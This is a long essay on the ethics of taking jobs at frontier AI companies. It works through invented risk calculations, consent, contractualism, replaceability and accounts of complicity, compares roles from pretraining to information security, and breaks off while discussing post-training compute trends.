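Oskar Schindler's work is the usual example of a job that passed the threshold. He ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 of his Jewish workers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Following in Schindler's footsteps*, people admire him because he saved so many people, didn't intend the harm, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. MacAskill argues that anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation has to explain why Schindler acted well.

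Schindler's example refutes an absolute rule against taking harmful jobs, but it supports few particular jobs. Schindler knew the people he was protecting, while someone who reduces the risk from AI will probably never learn whether they saved anyone. He also sabotaged his own production. An AI employee who did the same would have to deceive their colleagues, and 80,000 Hours advises its readers against dishonesty for a good cause. People remember Schindler because he succeeded, and they have mostly forgotten those who made the same bargain and only helped the regime.

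### A security job in numbers

Suppose an engineer is offered a job protecting the model weights at a frontier AI company. The numbers in this example are invented. By helping the company grow, she would bring powerful AI slightly closer and raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 10 million. By making the weights harder to steal, she would lower that chance by 5 in 10 million. Overall, she would lower it by 4 in 10 million.

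With 8 billion people alive, she adds 800 expected deaths and prevents 4,000, so she saves a net 3,200 lives in expectation. She almost certainly makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens.

The ratio of benefit to harm is 5. It would still be 5 if the catastrophe threatened a thousand people, because the number of people at risk multiplies both the benefit and the harm. Higher stakes make a job's net benefit or net harm larger, but they don't help to show whether the job does more good than harm. The fact that humanity's survival is at stake therefore doesn't justify every job.

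The engineer passes the first step of the procedure and falls far short of the threshold of 100, so she has to ask the four questions. She doesn't use the harm as a means. The people she endangers haven't consented. Whether the arrangement exploits them or is unjust is open to argument, since the company's owners and staff take much of the profit while everyone shares the risk.

### The problem of consent

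The public never agreed to the risk, so the answer about consent ought to stop her, and it would stop almost anyone at a frontier AI company. The article's first example of consent is a poker game whose loser knew the stakes and chose to play. Schultz, in *Moral Decision-Making for a Job Search*, similarly argues that selling someone a cheeseburger doesn't harm them if they know the downsides. An AI company's customers may likewise accept the risks of using a chatbot, but they can't consent for the neighbours who would die in the same catastrophe.

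The procedure conflicts here with the article's own account of side effects. 80,000 Hours says that a harm that is only a side effect is likely to be permissible if the benefit is substantially larger, perhaps 2 to 5 times as large. Its example is civilian deaths in a just war. But the civilians don't consent, so under its procedure 80,000 Hours would advise against the act that the example is meant to justify.

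The two are consistent only if lack of consent raises the ratio a job needs and doesn't forbid the job outright. The article allows this reading because it says the answer depends on the situation. But it gives no figure for how much higher the ratio must be when nobody has consented, so the engineer's ratio of 5 may or may not be enough.

Treating consent as a veto would also forbid most of ordinary life. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a blameless driver kills Bob, who is out walking his dog. Such accidents are bound to happen in a large city, so if every victim could veto driving, nobody could drive. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes a similar complaint about the principles that some philosophers have proposed in place of adding up harms and benefits. She thinks many of these principles still add up harms and benefits under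 another name, and that the others work only in a few odd cases and "would rule out all action" if extended to everyday risks.

Road traffic is a weak precedent for AI, though. Bob could drive too, and he benefited from other people's driving all his life. The risk to him was also small and well understood, while estimates of the risk from AI vary widely.

### When the job lowers everyone's risk

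The engineer has a good reply to the objection about consent. Her work endangers and protects the same people, and each of them is safer if she takes the job.

Contractualism makes this reply precise. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject on their own behalf. The test is what people could reasonably reject, not what they do reject, so the fact that nobody asked the public doesn't settle the matter. The theory also rules out adding up small complaints from many people, which implies that we should save one person from death before sparing any number of people a headache.

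Contractualists have to decide when to measure a complaint about risk. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick measures it before anyone knows the outcome, a position known as ex ante contractualism. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), Rüger explains Frick's view in order to criticise it.

In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die. Under a theory that only the worst outcome for any child matters, the first vaccine is better, since dying is far worse than losing the use of a leg.

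Frick thinks this is a mistake. Rüger illustrates why by giving a healthy life a value of 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The safe vaccine is then worth 8 to each child, while the risky one is worth

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

A guardian who cared only about one child would choose the risky vaccine, and so would every other child's guardian. Whoever makes the choice can therefore truthfully tell each child that it was in that child's own interest.

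The engineer can say the same to everyone alive, because taking the job adds a 1 in 10 million chance of death for each person and removes a 5 in 10 million chance. Other writers have used this idea to reinterpret the rule against harm. *“First, do no harm”?* applies it to medical screening, which leads some healthy people to have treatment they never needed, and examines how a screening programme changes each person's prospects beforehand. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* explores the view that if an act raises nobody's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. If that is right, the engineer needs no special margin, and a ratio just above 1 might be enough.

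This reply works for fewer jobs than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing from modern life. Air travel exposes him to a small risk of death from falling debris and gives him nothing he values. The security job is easier to justify to Jeb than the flights are, because he too would die in the catastrophe that the engineer helps to prevent. A salesperson whose work speeds up AI can't offer Jeb the same justification, because he bears the risk and gets nothing he values if the benefits are better software or higher profits.

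Even the engineer's work may leave some people worse off once we count less extreme harms. Suppose that by speeding up AI she adds a 1 in 200,000 chance that a particular translator will lose her livelihood, and that the translator considers this a tenth as bad as dying. The added harm is then equivalent to a 5 in 10 million chance of death, which outweighs the 4 in 10 million benefit the translator gets from the engineer's work. The engineer's job is no longer in the translator's interest, so the engineer needs a different justification for imposing the risk on her.

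The engineer can't answer that billions of other people gain, because under this theory she can't add up their gains. Frick applies this restriction to the case of Jones, a trapped miner. The money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has as much at stake. He admits that this goes too far if there are 1,000 future miners and rescuing Jones would mean 20 more deaths on average, and he would then also count overall well-being. Someone who defends an AI job by appeal to future generations faces a similar difficulty. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran argues that the case for improving the far future conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up claims in this way.

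Rüger objects that Frick's theory allows the trade-offs it was meant to prevent. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. Someone must choose whether the villain shoots at one weak box, killing the person inside, or at 25 strong boxes, leaving those hostages with a permanent but fairly minor disfigurement. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, a contractualist saves that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Suppose being unharmed is worth 10, disfigurement 9.5 and death 0. Shooting at the weak box then has an expected value of 9.62 for each hostage, and shooting at the strong boxes 9.52. Frick's theory therefore lets one person die to spare 25 others a minor harm, just because nobody knows who that person is.

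The objection doesn't apply well to a catastrophe that kills everyone, since nobody would survive to benefit from what killed the others. It is more serious for harms short of extinction. A model that makes life slightly easier for millions of people might also lead a few of them to kill themselves, and the fact that users don't know which of them will die seems a poor excuse for releasing it. The people harmed also seem to deserve compensation, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a theory like Frick's can't explain why.

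Lowering everyone's risk also does not answer the question about exploitation. 80,000 Hours points out that many people object to sweatshops even when the workers are better off with the job. Similarly, the public may be safer because the engineer works at the company and still have a justified complaint that the company put them in danger.

### When the estimate may have the wrong sign

All of this assumes that the job lowers the risk, but nobody can observe a change of 4 in 10 million, so the engineer has to calculate it from other guesses.

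Suppose she thinks that the company's security team lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and that she would contribute 1/200 of that effect. The benefit of her work, by her estimate, is then a 5 in 10 million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. She also thinks that the company raises the chance by 0.5 percentage points by speeding up AI, and that she would speed it up a tenth as much as the average of its 5,000 employees. The harm is then an increase of 1 in 10 million. The table shows what happens if some of these guesses are wrong by a factor of ten.

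| Assumption | Risk added, per 10 million | Risk removed, per 10 million | Benefit divided by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The security team is a tenth as effective | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She adds as much speed as the average colleague | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both changes | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

A single tenfold error can make a job that increases the risk look like one that reduces it, and errors of that size are easy to make with quantities nobody has measured. If the estimated good is 100 times the estimated harm, the job would still break even if the good were overestimated tenfold and the harm underestimated tenfold. So even a consequentialist has some reason to want a large margin.

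A consequentialist might reply that the engineer should just act on her best estimate, since the errors could equally go the other way. That works only if the estimate already allows for the ways she could be wrong. Suppose that, like the Anthropic employee, she sees a 25% chance that her own work is a horrible mistake. If she lowers the risk by 4 in 10 million when she is right but raises it by more than 12 in 10 million when she is mistaken, she should expect to do more harm than good, even though she is probably right. 80,000 Hours mentions, with less confidence than its main reasons, that there may be more ways for things to go very badly than very well, in which case people will tend to underestimate the harm.

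The doubt also weakens the claim that the job is in everyone's interest. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a person's complaint should depend on the objective risk they face, not on what someone else believed about it. On that view, the engineer can't justify her work to the public merely by saying she estimated it would benefit them on balance.

If a worker has no idea whether her job would raise or lower the risk, how much her uncertainty matters depends on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a sealed pair of magic dice. Rolling them earns a dollar and will either save a life or kill someone, with no way to tell which is more likely. People who think that harms weigh more than equal benefits should refuse to roll, and by the same reasoning they should refuse a job whose effect on the risk is equally unclear, whatever it pays. A consequentialist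 has no such reason to refuse, since turning the job down could also lead to more deaths.

MacAskill and Mogensen don't take this as an argument for refusing. They point out that almost everything people do has unpredictable effects on who lives and dies. Even a drive to the supermarket can delay other people slightly and so change which children they later conceive. If the dice are off limits, the drive seems to be too. They are unconvinced by the defence that such acts are in everyone's interest when judged beforehand. They think the most promising way to avoid the conclusion is to accept a demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

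Unlike someone with sealed dice, the engineer can investigate before she accepts the job. She can ask how the company has responded to attempts to steal its weights, what the security team has been able to change, and how much of the job is helping other teams release products faster. She won't learn from the answers whether the benefit is 5 in 10 million or 0.5 in 10 million, but she might learn that she has misjudged what the job is.

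## Whether one employee's contribution counts

The security engineer's figures assume that nobody else would do her job if she turned it down. But the company would probably hire someone else, and much of the good and the harm would happen anyway. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if one person declined it. Many people offer it as an excuse, saying that if refusing a job wouldn't prevent the harm, accepting the job doesn't cause it.

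### George, Glover and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973, in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, a page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life course, describes him as in poor health, with a wife who has to work and small children who are being harmed by the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the job won't disappear if George refuses it, and that the next candidate would pursue the research with more zeal.

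Williams thought a utilitarian has to tell George to accept the job, since his family would benefit and the weapons research would go more slowly. He thought this answer overlooks that people are especially responsible for what they do themselves, and that George would have to act against the convictions that make him who he is. Williams called this a matter of integrity, but he did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his companion case, Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting one of them himself, and Williams supposed that Jim should probably shoot.

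George differs from most applicants to AI companies in that his replacement would do more harm than he would, so his refusal makes things worse. If a very good engineer turns down a job building more powerful models, the company usually has to hire someone slightly less skilled, and the work goes a little more slowly.

Two years after Williams, Jonathan Glover published the paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". The Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), opens with a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but adds, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

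Glover also discusses people who say that their own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, still taught in courses such as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a hundred baked beans. Each bandit steals one lunch and clearly harms someone. The following week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that nobody notices the loss of one bean. Glover answers with what he calls the principle of divisibility, which holds that if it takes a hundred such thefts to do a noticeable harm, each thief has done a hundredth of it.

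He applies the principle only to harms that come in degrees. Other harms happen all at once when a threshold is passed, and one person's contribution usually makes no difference to them, just as one extra vote usually doesn't change who wins an election. Work on AI can do both kinds of harm. If a thousand engineers together bring a powerful system forward by 100 days, each brings it forward by 2.4 hours on average. Those 2.4 hours will almost never determine whether a catastrophe happens, but there is a small chance that they will, and the harm would be very large. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* makes a similar point about labour markets: one extra worker has, in expectation, a thousandth of the effect of a thousand extra workers.

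That answers the bandits' excuse but not the scientist's. Dividing up the harm doesn't show that he should refuse his share if someone else will take it.

### MacAskill's argument from replaceability

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013) turned the scientist's excuse into an argument for some controversial careers. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker, and the person who would otherwise get the job would save nine. She then makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill calculates harm in the same way. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and donates from her salary, another engineer misses out on the job, and the company probably emits about as much carbon dioxide as it would have anyway. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. MacAskill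 thinks the victims of climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

MacAskill limits the argument in several ways. It covers careers he calls morally controversial, such as those in oil or arms companies, but not reprehensible ones, such as contract killing. If Sophie's choices change who gets hurt, even without increasing the total harm, some people are worse off because of her, and the good she does has to justify harming them as a side effect. MacAskill asks only which career an altruistic person has most reason to choose, and says he isn't discussing what anyone is obliged to do.

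MacAskill replies to Williams that most people aren't in George's position, since many graduates have no deep commitment against a particular industry. A climate campaigner who does have one may be making a mistake by refusing a job in that industry, if her underlying aim is to protect people from climate change and the job would let her fund more of that work. MacAskill gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx. He thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

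An AI employee can use this reply only if the job leads to something comparable, such as large donations or a real improvement in safety. Replaceability can cancel some of a job's harm, but it doesn't create any good. MacAskill also assumes Sophie does no more damage than the person she displaces. He suggests she might even do less, since she cares about emissions and the typical petroleum engineer doesn't. It is hard to imagine how someone whose whole job is to make models more capable could do less damage than a replacement, unless they do the job badly on purpose.

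### How much of the harm remains

The argument is easier to assess with a formula. Let *H* be the harm a person would do in the job, *p* the chance that the company would otherwise fill the post, and *r* the harm the replacement would do as a fraction of *H*. The harm the person adds by accepting is

marginal harm = *H* − *p* × *r* × *H* = *H* × (1 − *pr*)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the company would otherwise fill the post with someone else, who would be 90% as effective. Then *pr* is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and 28% of the harm remains after subtracting what the replacement would have done. These figures are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with other values.

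| Chance that the company fills the post | Replacement's harm, compared with the person's | Share of the harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 95% | 95% | about 10% |
| 80% | 90% | 28% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 125% | −25% |

The excuse works fully only if the company is certain to find someone just as effective. The negative figure is for George, who would reduce the harm by accepting the job. If the laboratory had only an 80% chance of finding anyone else, the replacement would have to do over 25% more harm than George for accepting to be the less harmful choice.

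A reduced harm can still be a large one. The security engineer added 800 expected deaths by helping her company grow. If 28% of that harm remains, she still added 224 expected deaths.

The same subtraction applies to the good she does. She prevented 4,000 expected deaths, and 28% of that is 1,120, so the ratio of good to harm is still 5. The ratio changes if she is easier to replace in one respect than in the other. Suppose there is still an 80% chance of a replacement, who would speed up AI as much as she does but be only half as good at security. She then adds 160 deaths and prevents 2,400, a ratio of 15. If the replacement would instead be just as good at security but speed up AI only half as much, she adds 480 deaths and prevents 800, and the ratio falls below 2. A safety researcher who says "someone else would have sped up AI anyway" therefore also has to ask whether someone else would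 have done the safety research.

### Why the discount may be small

80,000 Hours helped to make the argument popular. Its early article *The replaceability effect* argued that plenty of people want top banking jobs, and that a banker who cares about ethics will probably make better choices than the person who would otherwise have the job. The organisation later became much more cautious. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), its co-founder Benjamin Todd admitted that it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. He still thinks it right to ask what would have happened otherwise, but says that people rarely know the answer and so can't assume that their true impact is much smaller than it looks.

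One of his reasons is that a company may not find anyone else at the same salary. Another is that the person who gets the offer is the top candidate. Organisations often say they find it very hard to hire, and Todd infers that the next best candidate is often a much worse fit. Both reasons make the discount smaller. 80,000 Hours later applied the same points to frontier AI companies, where high salaries and fast hiring suggest that a shortage of talent is holding them back. If the work is harmful, someone who is unusually good at it does more harm.

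How much difference one employee makes depends on the job. High salaries are a sign that qualified people are scarce, but they also attract applicants. When a junior job has hundreds of strong candidates, the runner-up may be almost as good as the person hired. The gap between them could be large for a job that only a few dozen people in the world can do well.

Todd's remaining reason is that the person who doesn't get the job will work somewhere else. If a displaced engineer becomes a schoolteacher, the world has one fewer person building AI, but if he joins a rival company, he does the harm there instead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he joins a rival and does as much harm there as he would have done in the original post. This adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the 0.28 already counted, so 64% of the harm remains. But the rival might have hired somebody else in his place, and that person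 also has to work somewhere. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this chain of replacements, which nobody can trace to the end, the iteration effect.

Economists have a way around the problem. They can ask how many extra jobs come into existence in an industry when one more person decides to work in it. The newcomer lowers pay very slightly. Some firms respond by hiring more people, and some existing workers respond by leaving for other industries. In the simplest model, the number of extra jobs is

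*e*<sub>d</sub> / (*e*<sub>s</sub> + *e*<sub>d</sub>)

where *e*<sub>d</sub> measures how strongly firms respond to a change in pay, and *e*<sub>s</sub> how strongly workers do. If both respond equally, one newcomer adds half a job on average. If firms respond four times as strongly as workers, the newcomer adds 0.8 of a job. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, uses the same fraction to argue that applicants are seldom fully replaceable.

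80,000 Hours tentatively estimates how many jobs one more applicant adds in several kinds of work. Where regulators fix the number of places, as in British medical schools, the applicant adds almost none. In banking and consultancy, the figure is probably less than half a job, because people in those industries can easily move elsewhere. In charities, it may be between half a job and a whole one, because people who want to work for a charity tend to stay. It may be close to one in very specialised organisations that struggle to find anyone suitable.

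Frontier AI companies don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Their researchers have rare skills, and many believe strongly in the work, which suggests a figure well above a half. But a company that has more good engineers than computer chips for them to use may gain little from hiring another. 80,000 Hours warns that a job seeker is very unlikely to find a study of the exact market they are entering. An applicant can learn more by asking the hiring manager what the team would do without them. Accepting the job probably makes more difference if the post has been open for eight months than if there are three finalists.

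### One part in six thousand

Some people defend capabilities work by arguing that one person's share of it is tiny. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects the opinions of 11 experts on whether people who worry about AI should take roles that advance it. One expert reasons that because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, one more researcher makes the field larger by 1 part in 6,000. The same expert thinks the benefits of having a safety-minded person in such a role are probably much larger, because that person can learn from other fields, influence norms and perhaps lead a new area of safety research.

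The figure is an average, and people don't contribute equally to progress. Another of the 11 says that talent in AI is extremely concentrated, and that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress. If a tenth of the 6,000 did 90% of the work that matters, each of those 600 people would contribute about 1 part in 670. Many others at the conference had little to do with building the most powerful models. The average is also a poor guide for someone whose flash of insight could bring artificial general intelligence forward by six months. A third adviser considers such a person, and thinks that telling the employer about the insight would probably do more harm than good.

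In another respect, the estimate is too high. It assumes that the field grows by one whole person, but the newcomer may partly replace someone else.

The more serious omission is the total harm to which each researcher contributes. Suppose that the combined work of all 6,000 researchers raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths. An equal share for each researcher would be about 13,000 deaths, which may be more harm than most people could do in any other career. The adviser avoids this conclusion by also believing that bringing AI forward now reduces safety only a little, compared with the benefit of being better prepared when the critical period comes. Someone who rejects that belief has no reason to be reassured by how small each researcher's share is. The adviser also says that the argument doesn't apply to large laboratories or funders,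 so a company can't use it to excuse what all its employees do together.

### When the substitute is a model

These calculations assume that the replacement is a person. A company that can give part of a job to a model depends less on any one applicant. Suppose a model could do 60% of an engineer's work immediately and as well as she could, and that the earlier figures hold for the rest. Without her, the company would still get 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 88.8% of the work done, so only about 11% of the harm would be due to her. The problem of the displaced candidate also disappears for the model's share, because taking over a model's tasks doesn't send another applicant to a different job. But the model uses computing power, and if the engineer does its tasks, the company can use those chips for something else, so she still adds to its output.

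Models can also make a person's contribution larger, since an engineer who directs a group of them may get far more done than she could alone. If models triple the output of whoever holds the post, *H* triples too, and 28% of the new harm equals 84% of the original harm. Both changes may happen at the same time to different people. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a forum post about careers in AI safety, reports that organisations expect to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to manage AI systems. If frontier companies follow the same pattern, it will become more plausible each year for a junior programmer to claim to be replaceable, and less plausible for a senior researcher to do so.

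The same reasoning applies to safety researchers. If models come to do much of the research on alignment, a person who joins a company to do that research will add less than she would today, unless she helps decide which problems the models work on and whether to believe their results.

Automation also weakens refusal as a way to slow a company down. Engineers who refuse together have some power as long as the company needs them to build its next model. But their refusal may delay the work only until AI models can do it instead. Even a short delay has some value to someone who thinks safety research needs more time.

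### Responsibility that doesn't depend on making a difference

If the company would immediately find someone just as good, then by this calculation the employee's work adds no harm. A consequentialist has no further objection, but most other moral theories still do. Todd gives the example that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman would otherwise have shot them a moment later.

*If you want to do the most good*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's Practical Ethics blog, objects that the replaceability argument has no moral limit. If it excuses any job that an equally qualified person would take, it excuses dealing drugs or dropping a nuclear bomb. In a comment, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed serious rights violations as the limit. A hitman violates someone's rights directly, while a banker may only contribute to harms attributable more to the financial system than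 to anyone in it. The post's author replied with a case in which ten hitmen each give one victim a dose of poison too small to kill. The reply is even stronger if nine doses would have been enough. Each hitman can then truthfully say that the victim would have died without his dose, and if that were an excuse, nobody would be responsible for the murder.

In philosophy, complicity means sharing moral responsibility for a wrong that others carry out. People who think that frontier AI companies wrong nobody therefore have no reason to worry about complicity. To compare the main accounts of complicity, assume that a company wrongs the public by imposing a risk of catastrophe without a good enough reason. One employee is an engineer who works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Another manages the staff canteen. Both know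 about the risk, and the company could replace either of them tomorrow.

**Taking part in a collective act.** Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally do their part in a collective act are accountable for what they do together, regardless of how much difference each of them makes. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that a single crew made almost no difference to the destruction, but each crew intended to do its part in the raid.

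The pretraining engineer is in a similar position. She is trying to make the training run succeed, and she is doing her part in it even if she dislikes the project and works only for the money. The canteen manager is a harder case. If he only wants to run a good canteen, and would do the same at a bank, he probably does not intend to play any part in building AI. But he is taking part if he keeps the kitchen open all night so that the team can finish a training run, because he wants the company to build AI before its competitors do.

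**Grading complicity.** In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked in humanitarian aid, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They judge it by how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. In their view, a contribution that turned out to be unnecessary can still count if the wrong might realistically have depended on it. They also think complicity is sometimes justified. For example, aid workers who feed refugees in a camp run by killers may be right to stay even if their work strengthens the killers.

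The engineer scores high on most of these questions. She knows what she is building, her work is central to it, and she probably wants it to succeed. Being easy to replace lowers her score somewhat, but not to zero, because the company might one day struggle to replace her. The canteen manager also knows what the company does, but his contribution is so remote that his score is close to zero. Carlsmith's default assumption that any employee helps an institution do more of what it already does applies to him too, but the canteen only saves staff the little time they would lose by going out for lunch.

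**Formal and material cooperation.** Catholic theologians developed an older account of when someone may contribute to another person's wrongdoing. Cooperation is formal, and always wrong, if the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention. It is material if the helper contributes without sharing that intention, like a servant who saddles a horse for a master on his way to an affair. Material cooperation can be permissible if the helper's own act isn't wrong and there is a good enough reason for it. The reason has to be stronger when the wrong is more serious or the help is closer to it. It can be weaker if the wrong would happen anyway, so replaceability has some weight.

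Whether the engineer's work is permissible depends on what the company does wrong. If the wrong is training a dangerous model at all, she is one of the people carrying it out. Many theologians would treat this as seriously as formal cooperation, even if she regrets the danger. If the wrong is the company's later decision to release the model without proper safeguards, she has supplied the means for it, and a serious reason might justify that. The canteen manager's help is remote in either case, and the need to earn a living is probably enough to justify it.

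| Account | Pretraining engineer | Canteen manager | Effect of being replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-making | No added harm if an equal substitute is certain | The same | Can remove the objection entirely |
| Kutz | Accountable for what the group does | Accountable only if he means to help build AI | None on whether the person is accountable |
| Lepora and Goodin | Highly complicit | Barely complicit | Lowers the grade |
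| Catholic account | Takes part in the wrong, or needs a serious reason for helping | Needs only an ordinary reason | Lowers the reason required |

The accounts disagree most about how an employee's attitudes matter. A canteen manager might hope the company will build superintelligence whatever the risk to the public, yet serve the same lunches as a manager who doesn't. On the Catholic account, sharing the company's willingness to endanger people could turn his work into formal cooperation, which no reason can justify. Kutz would count him as a participant if he cooks in order to help. For Lepora and Goodin, his shared purpose makes him more blameworthy, though he still contributes almost nothing. Their answer seems the most plausible in this case, because his hopes may reflect badly on him, but it is hard to believe they make serving lunch impermissible.

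The opposite case is an engineer who hates the project but stays because she would lose her right to live in the country if she left. Lepora and Goodin would grade her well below an enthusiastic colleague, since she acts less freely and doesn't share the company's purpose. Kutz would still hold her accountable for the model, because she intends to do her part in making it. Her reluctance may affect how others should respond to her, but she is still a member of the group. On the Catholic account, her situation counts as a reason for material cooperation, but it can't justify her work if training the model is itself the wrongdoing.

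On any of these accounts, the engineer can't say that the model has nothing to do with her because someone else would have trained it, but not all of them require her to resign. Kutz's theory is about what people have to answer for, and a person can have a good answer. If George took the laboratory job to slow the research down, there might be fewer chemical weapons as a result. He would still be one of the people who developed them, and he would owe an explanation to anyone they hurt.

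## Which roles are acceptable

Unlike George, who knew that his laboratory made weapons, an applicant to a frontier AI company often can't tell from the job title whether the work will make models more powerful, make them safer or just help sell them.

### The rule and its exceptions

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work if one of its primary effects is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It considers this rule reasonable while nobody knows how to build such AI safely. A job can have more than one primary effect, so one with a useful safety purpose can still break the rule.

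The organisation doesn't treat the rule as decisive in every case. Some jobs reduce the danger more than they speed up AI. A company might also be so much more responsible than its rivals that the world is safer if it moves faster. And slowing down now could make later progress more abrupt, because computing power would keep growing and developers could then use the surplus, known as a hardware overhang, all at once.

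The exception for a responsible company covers the most jobs. 80,000 Hours advises against research that makes models more powerful, and against general business roles such as product, marketing, fundraising, recruitment, sales and operations, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about them. Applicants judge for themselves whether they meet this seemingly high standard, and people who already admire a company will meet it easily.

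In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote in *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk. It changed this to "some roles" in the 2024 revision, and explained that events in between had made it more concerned about such work.

The table lists jobs from hardest to easiest to justify for someone who accepts the rule. The order depends on how directly the work makes models more capable and how much the work's benefits depend on the company behaving well. 80,000 Hours gives advice on most of these jobs but doesn't rank them.

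| Role | How it may add risk | How it may reduce risk | 80,000 Hours' default advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and scaling | Makes the next model more capable | Keeps a careful company at the frontier | Avoid |
| Reinforcement learning for capabilities | Makes the next model more capable | Keeps a careful company at the frontier | Avoid, but less harmful than scaling |
| Fundraising and publicity | Draws money and competitors into the field | Strengthens a careful company | Avoid |
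| Data centres | Supplies computing power for every model | Supplies safety teams as well | None specific |
| Products and sales | Brings in revenue for larger models | Strengthens a careful company | Avoid |
| General operations | Helps all teams work faster | Can help a safety team in particular | Avoid, with exceptions |
| Model character | Makes the product more attractive | Makes the model more honest and harder to misuse | None specific |
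| Policy | Can protect the company from regulation | Can tighten rules inside and outside the company | Consider |
| Alignment and interpretability | Can make models more useful | Can make models easier to control and understand | Consider |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Can give other teams a target to train for | Can reveal a reason to delay a release | Consider |
| Information security | Protects the company's lead | Keeps dangerous models from thieves | Consider |

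### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining staff design the model, prepare its data and keep a training run going for months on a very large number of chips. Every product the company later builds on the model inherits its abilities.

One of the 11 experts who gave 80,000 Hours anonymous advice singles out "AGI-bottleneck" work, which removes an obstacle to artificial general intelligence. The main example is work that makes training large models that understand the world more efficient, such as better model designs or hardware. The expert thinks this work is probably harmful on balance if the developers publish it, though not obviously so. It does less damage if it is useful only for today's chips, or if rivals are about to discover the same thing. A pretraining job does little by itself to protect against harm, so anyone who defends taking one has to defend the company.

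Post-training covers all the training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, staff typically build tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts them many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024, 80,000 Hours reported a general view that post-training speeds up transformative AI less than scaling does, because scale, better data and better algorithms would drive the next generation of models. It added that post-training makes better products, which attract investment.

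According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, most developers used to spend about 100 times as much computing power on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new techniques for training reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques give the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

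OpenAI very likely used less computing power to train GPT-5 (August 2025) than GPT-4.5 (February 2025). But GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and GPT-4.5 scores about 138. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Outside the frontier companies, the balance has shifted even further toward post-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company, which makes a programming tool, used more computing power to post-train its model than had been used to pretrain it.

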